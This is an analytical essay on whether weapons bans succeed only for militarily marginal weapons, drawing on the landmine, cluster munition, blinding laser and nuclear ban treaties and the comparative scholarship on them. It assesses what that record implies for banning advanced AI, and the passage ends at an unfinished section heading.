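# Low military utility as a precondition for successful weapons bans

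## Weapons bans and the argument from low military utility

A weapons ban is a treaty whose members give up a whole class of weapon. Four treaties often come up in arguments about when such bans work: those on blinding lasers (1995), anti-personnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area (2008), and nuclear weapons (2017). More than half of the world's states have joined each of the first three. None of the nine states with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban.

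A common explanation for why some states banned landmines while the nuclear powers kept their weapons is military utility. A weapon's military utility is how much more it helps a state win, deter or defend than the best alternative would. On this view, the states that banned landmines gave up little, while the nuclear powers would be giving up a great deal. Governments expect large economic and strategic gains from advanced AI (general-purpose AI at or beyond the present frontier, with civilian as well as military uses), so if states only ban what they can easily spare, a ban on advanced AI looks unlikely.

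### What a ban forbids

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, classify arms control measures by the stage of a weapon's life they restrict. Non-proliferation treaties apply earliest and are meant to keep the underlying technology from spreading. Bans don't restrict the technology but forbid members to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Limits on numbers allow members to build up to a set number of weapons. Rules on use apply only in war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, for example, forbade armies to use poison gas but let governments make and store it.

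Ceilings, rules on use and bans require very different sacrifices. Under a ceiling, a state keeps a working arsenal, and under a rule on use, it can hold the weapon in reserve in case an enemy breaks the rule. A ban allows neither. Ceilings can even coexist with rapid growth in arsenals. The political scientist Petrova (2025), in *Humanitarian Arms Control I*, puts the Cold War peak at some 70,000 nuclear warheads and notes that states acquired more than half of them after arms control efforts began in the early 1960s. A state's refusal to join a ban is therefore little evidence about whether it would accept a ceiling or a rule on use.

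The landmine treaty is the clearest example of a ban. Its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they must destroy their stocks within four years. The nuclear treaty goes further and forbids even the threat of use. The laser treaty fits less well, because Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits members from using or transferring lasers designed to blind permanently but does not mention production or stockpiling. Most writers still count it as a ban, including Scharre and Lamberth, who think it has worked remarkably well.

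### Humanitarian disarmament

The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions came out of what diplomats call humanitarian disarmament, the practice of banning weapons because of the harm they do to people. Smaller states and campaign groups usually lead these efforts. Petrova contrasts this practice with Cold War arms control, in which the two superpowers bargained over their own arsenals to keep relations stable and, because they distrusted each other, wanted to be able to verify that the other side kept the agreement.

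The humanitarian treaties have almost no verification. Members file annual reports, and campaign groups publish their own monitoring and shame violators. According to Rutherford (1999), in *The Hague and Ottawa Conventions*, this was a deliberate choice for the landmine treaty. The major powers had already declared their opposition, so the treaty's supporters wanted as many other states as possible to join as a counterweight, and intrusive inspections would have deterred some. The supporters also moved the talks out of the usual forum, the 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions require consensus and every state that wanted to keep its mines therefore had a veto. The separate process used majority rules, so the United States could ask for exceptions but could not insist on them.

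This approach rests on the theory that a ban with many members stigmatizes the weapon. The stigma harms the reputation of anyone who uses or holds it, which puts pressure on governments that never signed. The laser protocol, by contrast, is part of the CCW, so no major power in that body had to accept a text it opposed.

### Who has joined

The landmine treaty reached 162 members when Lebanon joined in May, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Mines Action Canada counts 112 members of the cluster munitions convention in September 2026. The UN disarmament office's list, *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, shows 111 for the blinding lasers protocol in March 2025. The nuclear ban treaty has 75 members, and another 26 states have signed but not yet ratified it, according to *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report reprinted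 by allAfrica.

| Weapon | Year of treaty | Parties | Main absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | 111 (March 2025) | Iran, North Korea, Syria, Myanmar |
| Anti-personnel landmines | 1997 | 162 | United States, Russia, China, India, South Korea; Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left |
| Cluster munitions | 2008 | 112 | United States, Russia, China, Ukraine; Lithuania has left |
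| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | 75 | United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel, North Korea |

The United States, Russia and China belong to the laser protocol and to none of the other three treaties. More states have stayed out of the nuclear treaty than the nuclear row shows. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that the states under American nuclear protection have also stayed out: the NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan. Most of these states own no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's.

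### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument from low military utility to AI has four premises and a conclusion.

1. States protect their own security before anything else.
2. The weapons that treaties have banned were worth little to the states that joined.
3. Nuclear weapons are worth a great deal to the states that possess them, and none of those states has joined the nuclear ban.
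4. Governments expect advanced AI to be worth more still.
5. Therefore a ban on advanced AI will not attract the states that matter.

Few people dispute that states put security first, but that alone doesn't settle whether a state will keep a weapon it values. Scharre and Lamberth state the premise outright, and treat a weapon's military value as the biggest influence on whether states want to control it. They also describe a state as weighing its wish to keep a weapon against its wish to restrain the same weapon in enemy hands. A state that cares only about security might therefore give up a useful weapon if its rival did the same.

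Rutherford gives the bluntest version of the claim that states sacrifice little by joining these bans: "Most states that sign give up nothing they need to defend themselves." He did not oppose the bans, and was explaining why a treaty with hardly any verification could be worth joining. An undetected breach of a landmine ban would not endanger anyone's national security, while an undetected breach of a nuclear ban might. If that is right, a ban on something as valuable as advanced AI would need much better verification than the humanitarian treaties ever had. Rutherford's list of dispensable weapons runs from expanding bullets to landmines. It also includes poison gas, which is odd because armies used gas extensively in the First World War despite an earlier declaration against it.

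The claim that nuclear-armed states stayed out of a ban because nuclear weapons are valuable is circular if the only evidence of that value is that they stayed out. Showing the value requires separate evidence, such as what a state spends on the weapons and what role they have in its war plans.

The premise about AI is a forecast. It is also easy to confuse with the worry that AI is hard to control even for governments that want to control it. Scharre and Lamberth judge a ban on all military uses of AI to be probably infeasible for that reason, because the technology is widely available and has countless civilian uses. The argument from utility concerns governments that don't want to control AI.

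### Necessity, tendency and selection

We can draw conclusions about a new technology from four treaties only if some general rule connects them to it. Writers on the subject switch between three such rules, which have quite different implications.

The necessity version of the argument is that a ban succeeds only if the weapon has low military utility. Anyone who says flatly that a ban on advanced AI cannot work needs a claim this strong. This version is the easiest to refute, because a single counterexample is enough. It would have to be a weapon that armed forces valued when their governments banned it, that had no adequate lawful substitute, and that they then went without. Scharre and Lamberth reject this version as "oversimplified", but grant that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective.

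A weaker version of the argument is that the less useful a weapon is, the more likely a successful ban becomes. A single exception would not refute this. Refuting it would require showing, across many cases including failed attempts at bans, that useful weapons are successfully banned about as often as useless ones. This is hard to do well because governments seldom open talks about a weapon they prize, so the useful weapons that do become the subject of talks are probably unusual in some other way. If the tendency applies to AI, its military usefulness lowers the odds of a ban without ruling one out, and other conditions, such as clear rules or good verification, could raise them.

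The selection version holds that the states that join a ban are those to which the weapon matters little, however much it matters to others. Even a ban on the most powerful weapon in existence would fit this version if its members neither had the weapon nor relied on it. The evidence against the selection version would be states that held the weapon in quantity, planned to use it, and joined about as readily as everyone else.

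The evidence from Finland and Poland points both ways. Both became full members of the landmine treaty in 2012, and each then destroyed about a million mines, according to an account on ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. According to the same account, both had first wanted to be sure their armed forces could find viable alternatives. This suggests that by 2012 they thought the mines dispensable, so giving them up may have been less of a sacrifice than it looks. Both have since left the treaty, along with the three Baltic states, citing Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports. The entry of two large holders counts somewhat against the selection version, but their exit when the threat grew counts for it and seems weightier, because it shows membership changing with military need within the same country.

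### Three measures of success

The necessity and tendency versions both refer to a ban "succeeding", so neither can be tested until success is defined. If success means having many members, the nuclear ban, with 75, has arguably succeeded, and the necessity version is false. If it means having the main users and producers as members, the nuclear ban has failed completely, and the necessity version could still be true. Success could also mean that states outside the treaty have changed their behaviour. Scharre and Lamberth come closest to this definition, since they call arms control successful when it restrains what states develop, deploy or use.

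The landmine treaty's success depends on the measure used. It is the most successful of the four by number of members, but much less so when judged by users and producers. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, and Landmine Monitor (2025), the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found that India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing mines. Still, many members had stockpiles to give up, and 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

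Countries outside the landmine ban followed it much more closely in 2010 than in 2026. Global Rift, a newsletter, writes that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using landmines. The United States kept a moratorium on exporting mines for 32 years, then broke it in 2024 by sending them to Ukraine. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran all used mines in the latest monitoring year.

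Counting members is a flawed measure because a state can violate the treaty and still be counted. Ukraine is still one of the 162, although it has used mines during the war and has declared its obligations suspended, a step the treaty does not allow.

### Realist critics and Petrova's reply

The necessity version has its home among realists, the school of international relations that explains what states do by their pursuit of power and security. In realist eyes the humanitarian treaties only touch marginal weapons. Petrova (2018), in *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, sums up their position as the view that "only militarily useless weapons ever get banned", and sets out to answer it. (Her article also takes on critics from the opposite direction, who think such treaties lend respectability to war and to American dominance.)

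Petrova replies that campaigners forced decisions about landmines and cluster munitions, which used to belong to military commanders and arms control diplomats, into public debate. There they argued from rules that armed forces already professed to follow, such as the duty to spare civilians. This is the "immanent critique" of her title, which means holding an institution to its own stated principles. An army that claims to distinguish soldiers from civilians has trouble defending a bomblet that lies in a field for years until a child picks it up. Campaigners who argue this way can win by showing that a weapon's effects break the army's own rules, without proving that the weapon is useless. She argues that the resulting treaties restrained American policy and undermined its legitimacy, even though the United States joined neither.

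That claim is about outsiders' behaviour, so a realist who looks only at who joined could accept it without conceding anything. It is also difficult to establish. The American export moratorium, for example, lasted 32 years and ended in 2024, so it must have begun in 1992, five years before the landmine treaty existed. The treaty can't have prompted the moratorium, though it may have helped to keep it in place. The campaign for a ban, which also began in 1992, might have had some part in starting it.

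## What military utility means and how much it explains

Testing the argument from low military utility takes a definition precise enough to apply to a weapon before anyone has proposed a treaty.

### The parts of military utility

Military utility compares a weapon with the best alternative, so we can write it as a difference. If V(A) is how well a state can expect to win, deter or defend with arsenal A, then the utility of a weapon w is V(A + w) − V(A + s), where s is the best lawful substitute the state could have for the same money. Nobody can calculate V precisely, but the formula shows that utility depends on the rest of the arsenal, the available substitutes and the enemy, as well as on the weapon itself.

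*Military utility* (Andersson, Bang and colleagues, 2015) similarly defines the term as a combination of a system's effectiveness, its fit with the forces that would use it, and its affordability, always for a particular military actor in a particular context. *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), from the history blog ACOUP, also ties the usefulness of gas to context, saying that it doesn't work "at least within our modern tactical systems". An army that fought differently might get more use out of it.

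A weapon has high utility if it reaches targets that nothing else can reach, can decide a war, has no substitute, and works against the enemy the state expects to fight. Weapons often have some of these qualities without the others. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, distinguishes a weapon's ability to reach the enemy from its ability to win wars. Incendiary weapons reach soldiers in bunkers and trenches in ways that few other weapons can match, and Watts thinks this largely explains why states have restricted their use near civilians but still allow armies to use them against soldiers. Yet flamethrowers do not decide wars. Nuclear weapons are his best example of a weapon that can, and he expects any new weapon of comparable power to be just as hard to regulate.

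An effective weapon can also be easy to give up if other means do the same job. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, the legal scholar Crootof (2015) therefore treats effectiveness and the availability of other means as separate traits. For example, a laser that permanently blinds enemy troops disables them, but so does one that dazzles them temporarily.

A weapon's military utility can depend heavily on the enemy, as the case of expanding bullets shows. In the 1890s Britain began making them at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, because the small-calibre bullets of its new rifle often failed to stop an attacker. At the Hague peace conference of 1899 the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that European soldiers would stop fighting once wounded, while colonial opponents, whom he called savages, would keep charging. His racist argument implied that expanding bullets had high utility against colonial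 opponents and very little against Europeans. Britain accepted the ban on expanding bullets in 1907. The ban applied only in wars between its members, so it did not cover the colonial wars for which Britain had wanted the bullets.

### Real and perceived utility

Governments sign treaties based on how useful they believe a weapon is, and they are often wrong. A discussion of chemical weapons published by the US veterans' organisation American Legion (2013) describes a long record of "contradictory assessments", in which some people thought gas was here to stay and others thought different methods could do its job. Watts notes that strategists have also long debated whether anyone could win a war by using nuclear weapons against an enemy that has them too, but the states that own them remain convinced of their value.

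Perceived utility is therefore the right measure for explaining why a state signed. Real utility becomes important later, in war, when militaries learn what the weapon can do and what they lose by obeying the rule. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) reports that Germany at first tried to follow the rule that submarines must surface and warn merchant ships before sinking them, but found that surfacing exposed the submarines to attack even by lightly armed merchant ships. A state that underrates a weapon can sign a treaty sincerely, then break it after discovering how useful the weapon is.

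A weapon's utility also varies between states. Crootof reports that many writers credit the relative success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons to their low value "for powerful states". A weaker state without an air force or a nuclear arsenal might value them more. A state can even want a weapon banned because it is useful to a rival. Watts calls weapons that threaten the existing order of power "disruptive", and observes that dominant states have repeatedly tried to outlaw them, as Britain did with submarines. Few if any of these attempts succeeded, because the states that stood to gain from the weapon had no reason to agree.

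Testing the selection version therefore requires measuring how useful the weapon is to each state that joins or stays out of the ban. For the necessity version, the relevant measure is how useful it is to the states whose restraint would count as success, usually the strong ones.

### Three comparative studies

Watts, a law professor and US Army Reserve lawyer, studied the legal history of 13 weapons or families of weapons, from poison and crossbows to nuclear arms. He looked at what states objected to in negotiations and how well the resulting rules held, and identified six features that seem to make a weapon "regulation-tolerant" or "regulation-resistant".

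Effectiveness and novelty both affect how easily a weapon can be banned, though the record on novelty is mixed, since states accepted early limits on some new weapons and resisted them on others. Widely deployed weapons are harder to ban, but they can still be banned. A weapon is easier to ban if field hospitals can't treat the wounds it causes, as with fragments that don't show up on X-rays. Disruptive weapons are very hard to ban. A bad public reputation makes a ban easier, and campaigners can build up that reputation deliberately.

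Crootof wanted to know whether states could successfully ban autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. She compared nine commonly cited cases. Bans or near-bans on crossbows, aerial bombardment and submarines had failed, and when she wrote there was no ban on nuclear weapons at all. The usual examples of success were cluster munitions, landmines, biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. She found eight traits that seem to raise the odds of success:

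- the weapon causes needless suffering;
- it is inherently indiscriminate;
- it is ineffective;
- other means can achieve the same military objective;
- the ban is clear and narrow;
- earlier rules already covered the weapon or similar ones;
- the public and campaign groups are engaged;
- enough states, including the relevant ones, are committed.

Some of these explain little even in her own account. Campaigners have said that nearly every weapon they wanted to ban causes needless suffering, so she doubts that this argument alone makes a ban much more likely. The failures had more in common, since most of them involved weapons that were both extremely effective and, at the time, the only way to do something.

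Scharre and Lamberth built on both studies and sorted the factors into those that make arms control desirable and those that make it feasible. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruelty to soldiers, danger to civilians and threats to political or strategic stability. Feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it and check that others do too, and on how many states have to cooperate. Arms control has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible. A weapon of real military value could therefore still be controlled if people found it horrible enough and control were feasible.

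| Study | Cases | What the study tries to explain | Place of effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watts | 13 weapons or families of weapons | Whether states tolerate or resist regulation, including rules on use | Perhaps the most important feature of the weapon, but legal principles are the "primary indicators" |
| Crootof | 9 weapons or kinds of warfare | Whether states enact a ban that limits use | One of eight unranked traits |
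| Scharre and Lamberth | 44 arms control measures | Whether states restrain their behaviour | The biggest influence on desirability |

### How high the studies rank effectiveness

Watts says only that effectiveness "may be" the most important consideration, so Scharre and Lamberth overstate his agreement with Crootof when they write that both treat it as arguably the most important factor. Watts also says that the best predictors of regulation are still three old principles of the law of war: weapons should not cause unnecessary suffering, armies must be able to aim them at soldiers rather than civilians, and fighting should not involve treachery. He adds his six features to these principles, and concedes that politics, culture or religion may outweigh any property of the weapon itself.

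Crootof lists ineffectiveness third and says in a footnote that she does not discuss the relative weight of her factors, though she calls state commitment the best indicator of success. Later the same year, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) merged her list with Watts's into 12 traits and put ineffectiveness first, but she didn't say the order was a ranking.

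The three studies agree that effective weapons are harder to ban, but that they can be banned. Watts says that landmines were effective and widely deployed, yet patient campaigning made them bannable. Crootof's main exception is chemical weapons, which she thinks have proved useful in many situations but which are under one of the more effective bans. Scharre and Lamberth argue that far more states would use gas if military value were all that counted. All three studies therefore support the tendency version of the claim and reject the necessity version. The strength of that support depends on how they decided which weapons were useful.

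### The circularity problem

The general rule risks the same circularity as the claim about nuclear weapons. Someone who believes that states never ban useful weapons can dismiss every counterexample by saying that the banned weapon can't have been very useful, or states would have kept it. No treaty could count against a claim defended this way. We also couldn't use the claim to predict whether states would ban the next weapon, because we would have to see who signed before judging the weapon's utility.

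Hindsight affects judgments of military utility in this literature, though nobody relies on it crudely. The idea that useless weapons are the ones that get banned goes back at least to 1928, when M. W. Royse, whom Crootof quotes, wrote that law restricts a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". Royse gave expanding bullets as an example of an inefficient weapon, but the British army had adopted them because it thought ordinary bullets were inefficient.

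Gas is a more serious example because experts disagree about it. Watts says that chemical weapons never seemed to offer enough military advantage to count as effective, so the ban on them supports the argument from utility. Crootof counts the ban as evidence against that argument because she says the weapons have proved their utility. Both readings of the history are credible, and their disagreement over the central case weakens the general rule that bans succeed only when a weapon has low military utility.

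Another weakness of Scharre and Lamberth's framework is that it weighs a weapon's horribleness against its value, and nobody has measured either. One can therefore explain any ban by saying that horribleness outweighed value, and any failure to ban by saying the reverse. Scharre and Lamberth admit that judgments of horribleness are "not always logical" and that it is unclear why death by poison should be worse than many other deaths in war. They also change what they mean by value between the two versions of their work. In 2022 they attributed the survival of nuclear weapons to the decisive battlefield advantage these weapons give. The 2023 article instead calls them "uniquely politically effective", which is much harder to test than battlefield advantage.

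Crootof's state commitment factor has the same problem more obviously. A ban needs willing states to succeed, so commitment will always accompany success, but it doesn't explain why the states were willing.

When a weapon is assessed long after it was banned, its low utility may be partly a result of the ban. The American Legion discussion observes that most weapons start out with serious flaws, which armies fix over the years as they learn where the weapon is useful. That process stopped for chemical weapons. If governments had kept spending money on gas for a century, it might work better than it does now.

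### Measuring utility independently

The way out is to use evidence that does not depend on treaty behaviour, preferably from before the negotiations. Several kinds exist:

- Combat studies record what a weapon did in actual wars. Watts notes that campaigners have begun to commission detailed research of this sort, including work on how often cluster bomblets fail to explode. Campaigners have a stake in the answer, as do the armed forces that defend the weapon.
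- Procurement tests ask whether a weapon is worth buying. The US Defense Department has run formal "military utility assessments" of technologies that were nearly ready for use. According to Meyers (2007), in *A Risk- and Fuzzy Set-Based Methodology*, however, there was no standard way of choosing the criteria, so the results may not be comparable from one weapon to the next.
- Spending and stockpiles show what a government will pay for. They can mislead if the weapon is cheap, or if an army keeps buying it out of habit.
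- Doctrine and war plans show what commanders intend to do with the weapon, and whether they have a fallback without it.
- Expert forecasts are the only option for weapons that do not yet exist. *Crowd Assessment of the Military Utility of Future Technologies* (2025) describes an established method for making them and tests a web application that lets experts contribute anonymously and in their own time.

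The measures have different faults, so agreement among them would be stronger evidence of a weapon's utility than any one measure alone. If an army had trained with a weapon, bought it in quantity and included it in its plans, and its government then gave it up with no good substitute, defenders of the necessity version could not easily argue that the weapon had been worthless.

The comparative studies make little use of such evidence. Scharre and Lamberth's summary table gives the type of rule, the motive and the degree of success for each of its 44 measures, but it has no column for military value, the factor they rank highest. Scoring each weapon's value from sources that predate the treaty, without knowing the outcome, would be a much better test than any of the three studies provides.

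### Early and late regulation

A weapon's perceived utility depends on when it is assessed. The peace researcher Neil Renic, in a project he presented at Oxford University, distinguishes rules made before a weapon is used in battle, rules made while its use is new and limited, and rules made after long and widespread use. Before first use, governments have only forecasts to go on, but after long use they have a combat record, as well as factories, trained units and officers whose careers depend on the weapon.

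This creates Collingridge's dilemma, named after David Collingridge, who wrote about the control of technology in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what needs controlling, but has become difficult to control by the time people do know.

This may make early bans easier, and there is some evidence that it does. Lamberth and Scharre count several successful bans on things that armed forces did not yet rely on, such as nuclear weapons on the seabed and military bases on the moon. But most of these also had little military value at the time, so we can't conclude from them that timing made the difference. Another reason for doubt, according to Watts, is that states tend not to deploy weapons that plainly break the law of war, so a weapon that nobody has deployed may be one that states had little interest in.

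Uncertainty can also make an early ban less likely. A government has a reason to keep its options open if it doesn't know what a weapon will be worth, and no reason to spend time on the weapon if it thinks it is a fantasy. Renic, writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2019), recalls that states rejected proposals to ban blinding lasers for almost a decade because they considered the weapons "science fiction". Governments took the proposals seriously only in the 1990s, when the weapons became practical and companies began to offer them for sale, so in this case growing military potential helped the ban.

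High expected utility can also make a ban more likely, by frightening the states that expect to lose from the weapon. Britain refused to ratify the 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but supported its renewal in 1907 because it had begun to worry that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy. The same prospect of useful aircraft turned France and Germany, which were ahead in aeronautics, away from the ban, and they did not ratify the renewal.

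### Few cases and many explanations

Even with perfect measures of utility, the small number of cases would limit what anyone could conclude. Eight yes-or-no traits can combine in 256 ways, and Crootof has only nine cases. The traits also tend to occur together. Blinding lasers were of limited value, had a good substitute, were not yet in service and fell under a narrow and clearly worded ban. Any one of these facts, or all of them together, might explain the ban's success.

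The three studies also overlap too much to count as three independent tests. Watts covers nearly all of Crootof's cases, while Scharre and Lamberth cover all of them and started from the other two studies' frameworks. All three leave out the 2017 nuclear ban, though Watts and Crootof wrote too early to include it.

Scholars study weapons that someone tried to control, which probably biases the results in more than one direction. Governments have never seriously tried to ban rifles or artillery, and adding such weapons to the sample would strengthen the link between usefulness and survival. But useless weapons often disappear without a treaty. ACOUP compares gas to bomber zeppelins, which armies gave up because they didn't work. If low utility were enough to produce a ban, there would be many more bans on obsolete weapons. Low utility may remove an obstacle to a treaty, but somebody still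 has to want one.

How success is judged matters too. In 2015, Crootof thought it was too early to judge the cluster munitions ban, and placed it last among the bans usually counted as successes because the main users had not joined. Scharre and Lamberth rate it "generally successful, with some exceptions". They count only six of the 44 measures in their table as outright failures, which leaves few cases for learning what makes arms control fail.

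The most informative comparisons in that table may be between different rules for the same weapon. The 1899 ban on gas shells failed in the First World War, but the 1925 ban on using gas mostly held on the battlefields of the Second. The 1980 rules on how armies could use landmines failed, while the 1997 ban generally succeeded. If utility explained everything, the two rules in each pair should have had similar results. Scharre and Lamberth attribute such differences largely to simplicity, since a complete ban is a clearer rule for armies to follow than a list of permitted uses.

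These comparisons are also confounded. Armies had learned much about what gas could and could not do by 1925, and the Cold War had ended by 1997, so the perceived utility of both weapons may have fallen. The two landmine treaties also bound different states. The 1997 ban may look better than the 1980 rules partly because the states with the most use for mines never joined it, as the selection version would predict.

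## Landmines: what the states that banned them gave up

Most armies once kept anti-personnel mines, so joining the 1997 treaty meant giving up a weapon for many governments. Landmines are therefore a good test of the selection version, if we can work out how useful the mines were to each government.

### What mines do for an army

An anti-personnel mine usually holds between 10 and 250 grams of explosive and goes off when somebody steps on it or pulls a tripwire. Anti-tank mines are much bigger and need the weight of a vehicle to set them off. Armies have mostly used both kinds in defence. A minefield delays attackers and steers them into places where artillery and other weapons can hit them. Anti-personnel mines also protect anti-tank mines, because enemy engineers have to get past the small mines to lift the large ones by hand. Armies also use anti-personnel mines around camps and outposts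 to keep out infiltrators.

In *Influence and Outcome*, the US Army officer Chester (1999) writes that American doctrine also uses mines to close off ground that an army has too few troops to defend. Chester thinks an army that gave up mines would be at a distinct disadvantage, and that numbers matter more for mines than for nuclear weapons. A government with 1,000 warheads is hardly better off than one with 500, since one or two could devastate an enemy, but a commander on the ground cares a great deal whether there are 500 mines or 1,000.

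A mine cost about $3 in the 1990s, but minefields burden the army that lays them. Soldiers have to fence, map, repair and watch a minefield, because an enemy can dig through an unwatched one. In Rhodesia, guerrillas with shovels crossed a 25-metre belt of mines in about two hours. They still got through after the army widened the belt to 300 metres and then to two kilometres. Rain and animals disturb the mines, and soldiers are sometimes hurt repairing the field. In the Korean War, the front moved and left minefields in the wrong place, and some patrols were so afraid of the safe lanes that they stopped at the edge. Chinese troops in Korea and the Viet Cong in Vietnam also dug up their opponents' mines and reused them.

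### The Red Cross study

Most of this evidence comes from the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996), the best-known study of whether the mines work. The ICRC commissioned it because talks on restricting mines kept failing on the assumption that armies needed them, which no published historical analysis had examined. Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier and combat engineer who had advised the UN on mine clearance, wrote the main text. The historian Geoffrey Best searched the major military libraries for published records. At a meeting in Geneva in February 1996, officers from several countries added cases from their own experience and unanimously agreed on the conclusions.

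The study covers 26 conflicts, from the North African campaign of 1942 to the month-long war between Ecuador and Peru in 1995. For each, Blagden looked at whether armies had followed the rules on marking and mapping mines and whether the mines had achieved anything militarily.

Armies seldom followed the rules. The main exception was the wars between India and Pakistan, which were short and fairly static. Many of the mines lay on good farmland that both countries wanted back, so both mapped their minefields and cleared them soon afterwards.

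Blagden found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines did much to decide the outcome. Iraq laid an estimated nine million mines of all kinds in Kuwait, but an American division broke through the Iraqi positions in two hours after expecting to need 18. In Korea and in the Iran-Iraq war, determined infantry walked across minefields and accepted the losses. An Indian general at the Geneva meeting estimated that well-trained troops breaching minefields in the wars with Pakistan had casualty rates as low as 1 to 3 per cent.

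Blagden concluded that the mines had, at best, "marginal tactical value" under demanding conditions. They succeeded completely only against civilians, as when the Iraqi government used them to stop farming in Kurdistan. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed the conclusions. Ten officers who reviewed the study in 2004 went further, and the ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?* records their view that no circumstances justify using the mines.

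### How far to trust it

The ICRC was not a neutral sponsor, as it had come out in favour of a total ban in February 1994, two years before the study appeared. The officers' unanimity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because military experts from various countries, convened by the ICRC in January 1994, had all agreed that mines were a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. The officers at the 1996 meeting attended in a personal capacity, which may have left them freer to disagree with their ministries. It may also mean that the ICRC invited people who already had doubts.

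The historical record is also thin. Best's search showed that military historians had written very little about what anti-personnel mines did. Blagden could find no study of what they had added to anti-tank mines in the Second World War. With so little recorded, the lack of evidence that anti-personnel mines were useful is only weak evidence that they were not.

Blagden's main test is also too strict for our purposes. Few weapons decide wars, and a mortar would probably fail it too. To have military utility, a weapon only has to do better than the best substitute, and a delay of a few hours could meet that standard. Blagden discusses such smaller benefits but relies largely on officers' recollections.

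Blagden wrote that none of the foreign armies in Vietnam kept full records of their minefields. Ian McLachlan, then Australia's defence minister, disputed this in a letter that the ICRC printed in the study. He said Australian troops had fenced, marked and recorded their minefields, and had cleared them before leaving.

The best support for Blagden comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which was working for the Pentagon and had no reason to favour a ban. In 1994 it concluded that anti-personnel mines were much less useful than anti-tank mines. It found that anti-personnel mines would be highly valuable only if enemy infantry got close to the defenders' positions, left their vehicles and attacked on foot, separately from their armour. The institute thought it far from obvious that future wars would be fought this way.

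### The American case and the Korean exception

The US Army calls mines a "force multiplier", meaning that a smaller force with mines can do the work of a larger one without them. Bromund (2022) argues for their military value at length in *The Biden Administration Is Wrong to Abandon Anti-Personnel Landmines*, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He cites studies by the US National Research Council and NATO, which both concluded that the mines give armies crucial tactical capabilities. In 2014 General Martin Dempsey, then the highest-ranking American officer, called them "an important tool". Bromund wants the United States to keep "non-persistent" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time and so should endanger fewer civilians.

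One of Bromund's main arguments is weak. He cites General Mark Milley, who held the same post in 2022 and testified that year that landmines had been critical to Ukraine's successes against Russian armoured vehicles. But the mines that stop armoured vehicles are anti-vehicle mines, which Bromund himself notes the treaty allows. The testimony supports keeping anti-personnel mines only if Ukraine needed them to protect its anti-vehicle mines.

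American policy has changed repeatedly:

| Year | President | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | Seek a global ban eventually; keep self-destructing mines for use anywhere and all types for Korea |
| 2004 | George W. Bush | Stop using persistent mines, including anti-vehicle ones, by 2010; keep non-persistent ones |
| 2014 | Obama | No anti-personnel mines outside Korea |
| 2020 | Trump | Allow non-persistent mines outside Korea again |
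| 2022 | Biden | No use outside Korea, and no production, purchase or export; work towards joining the treaty |

The Biden administration broke its own export rule when it sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. The American stockpile held about three million mines in 2014. The Pentagon expected them to start decaying in 2024 and to be useless by 2034, so without new production the United States would lose them whether or not it joined the treaty.

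Clinton, Obama and Biden all made an exception for Korea, where the case for mines is probably strongest. Blagden's officers thought armies had used mines as doctrine prescribes only when the front was fairly static and they had the time and resources to maintain the minefields. Korea's fortified border fits that description better than almost anywhere else, since it has hardly moved since 1953.

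In the Korean War, UN forces considered minefields a vital part of their defences, but Chinese infantry frequently came through them. Alfred Gray, a former commandant of the US Marine Corps, said he knew of no case in Korea, Panama or the Gulf in which American mines had really channelled the enemy.

### What the treaty left legal

The treaty bans mines that a person sets off by accident, but it allows anti-vehicle mines and devices that a soldier fires deliberately. The Claymore, which sprays metal fragments in one direction, is legal with a hand-held trigger but illegal with a tripwire. Armies can also use fences, ditches, patrols and gunfire.

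Some armies preferred such substitutes before the treaty existed. In 1988 South African commanders planned a 30-kilometre minefield in northern Namibia to delay a possible Cuban attack. Their engineers warned that it would take months and cost millions, and that the Cubans could drive around it in about half an hour. The army chose better intelligence and a higher state of readiness instead.

Blagden concedes that no single substitute does everything an anti-personnel mine is supposed to do. Unlike the substitutes, a mine can detonate with no soldier present. But barrier minefields have mostly failed when left unwatched, and a soldier who is watching can fire a Claymore instead. So an army with plenty of soldiers gives up fairly little by joining the treaty, and one with few soldiers and a long border gives up more.

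### The selection version, state by state

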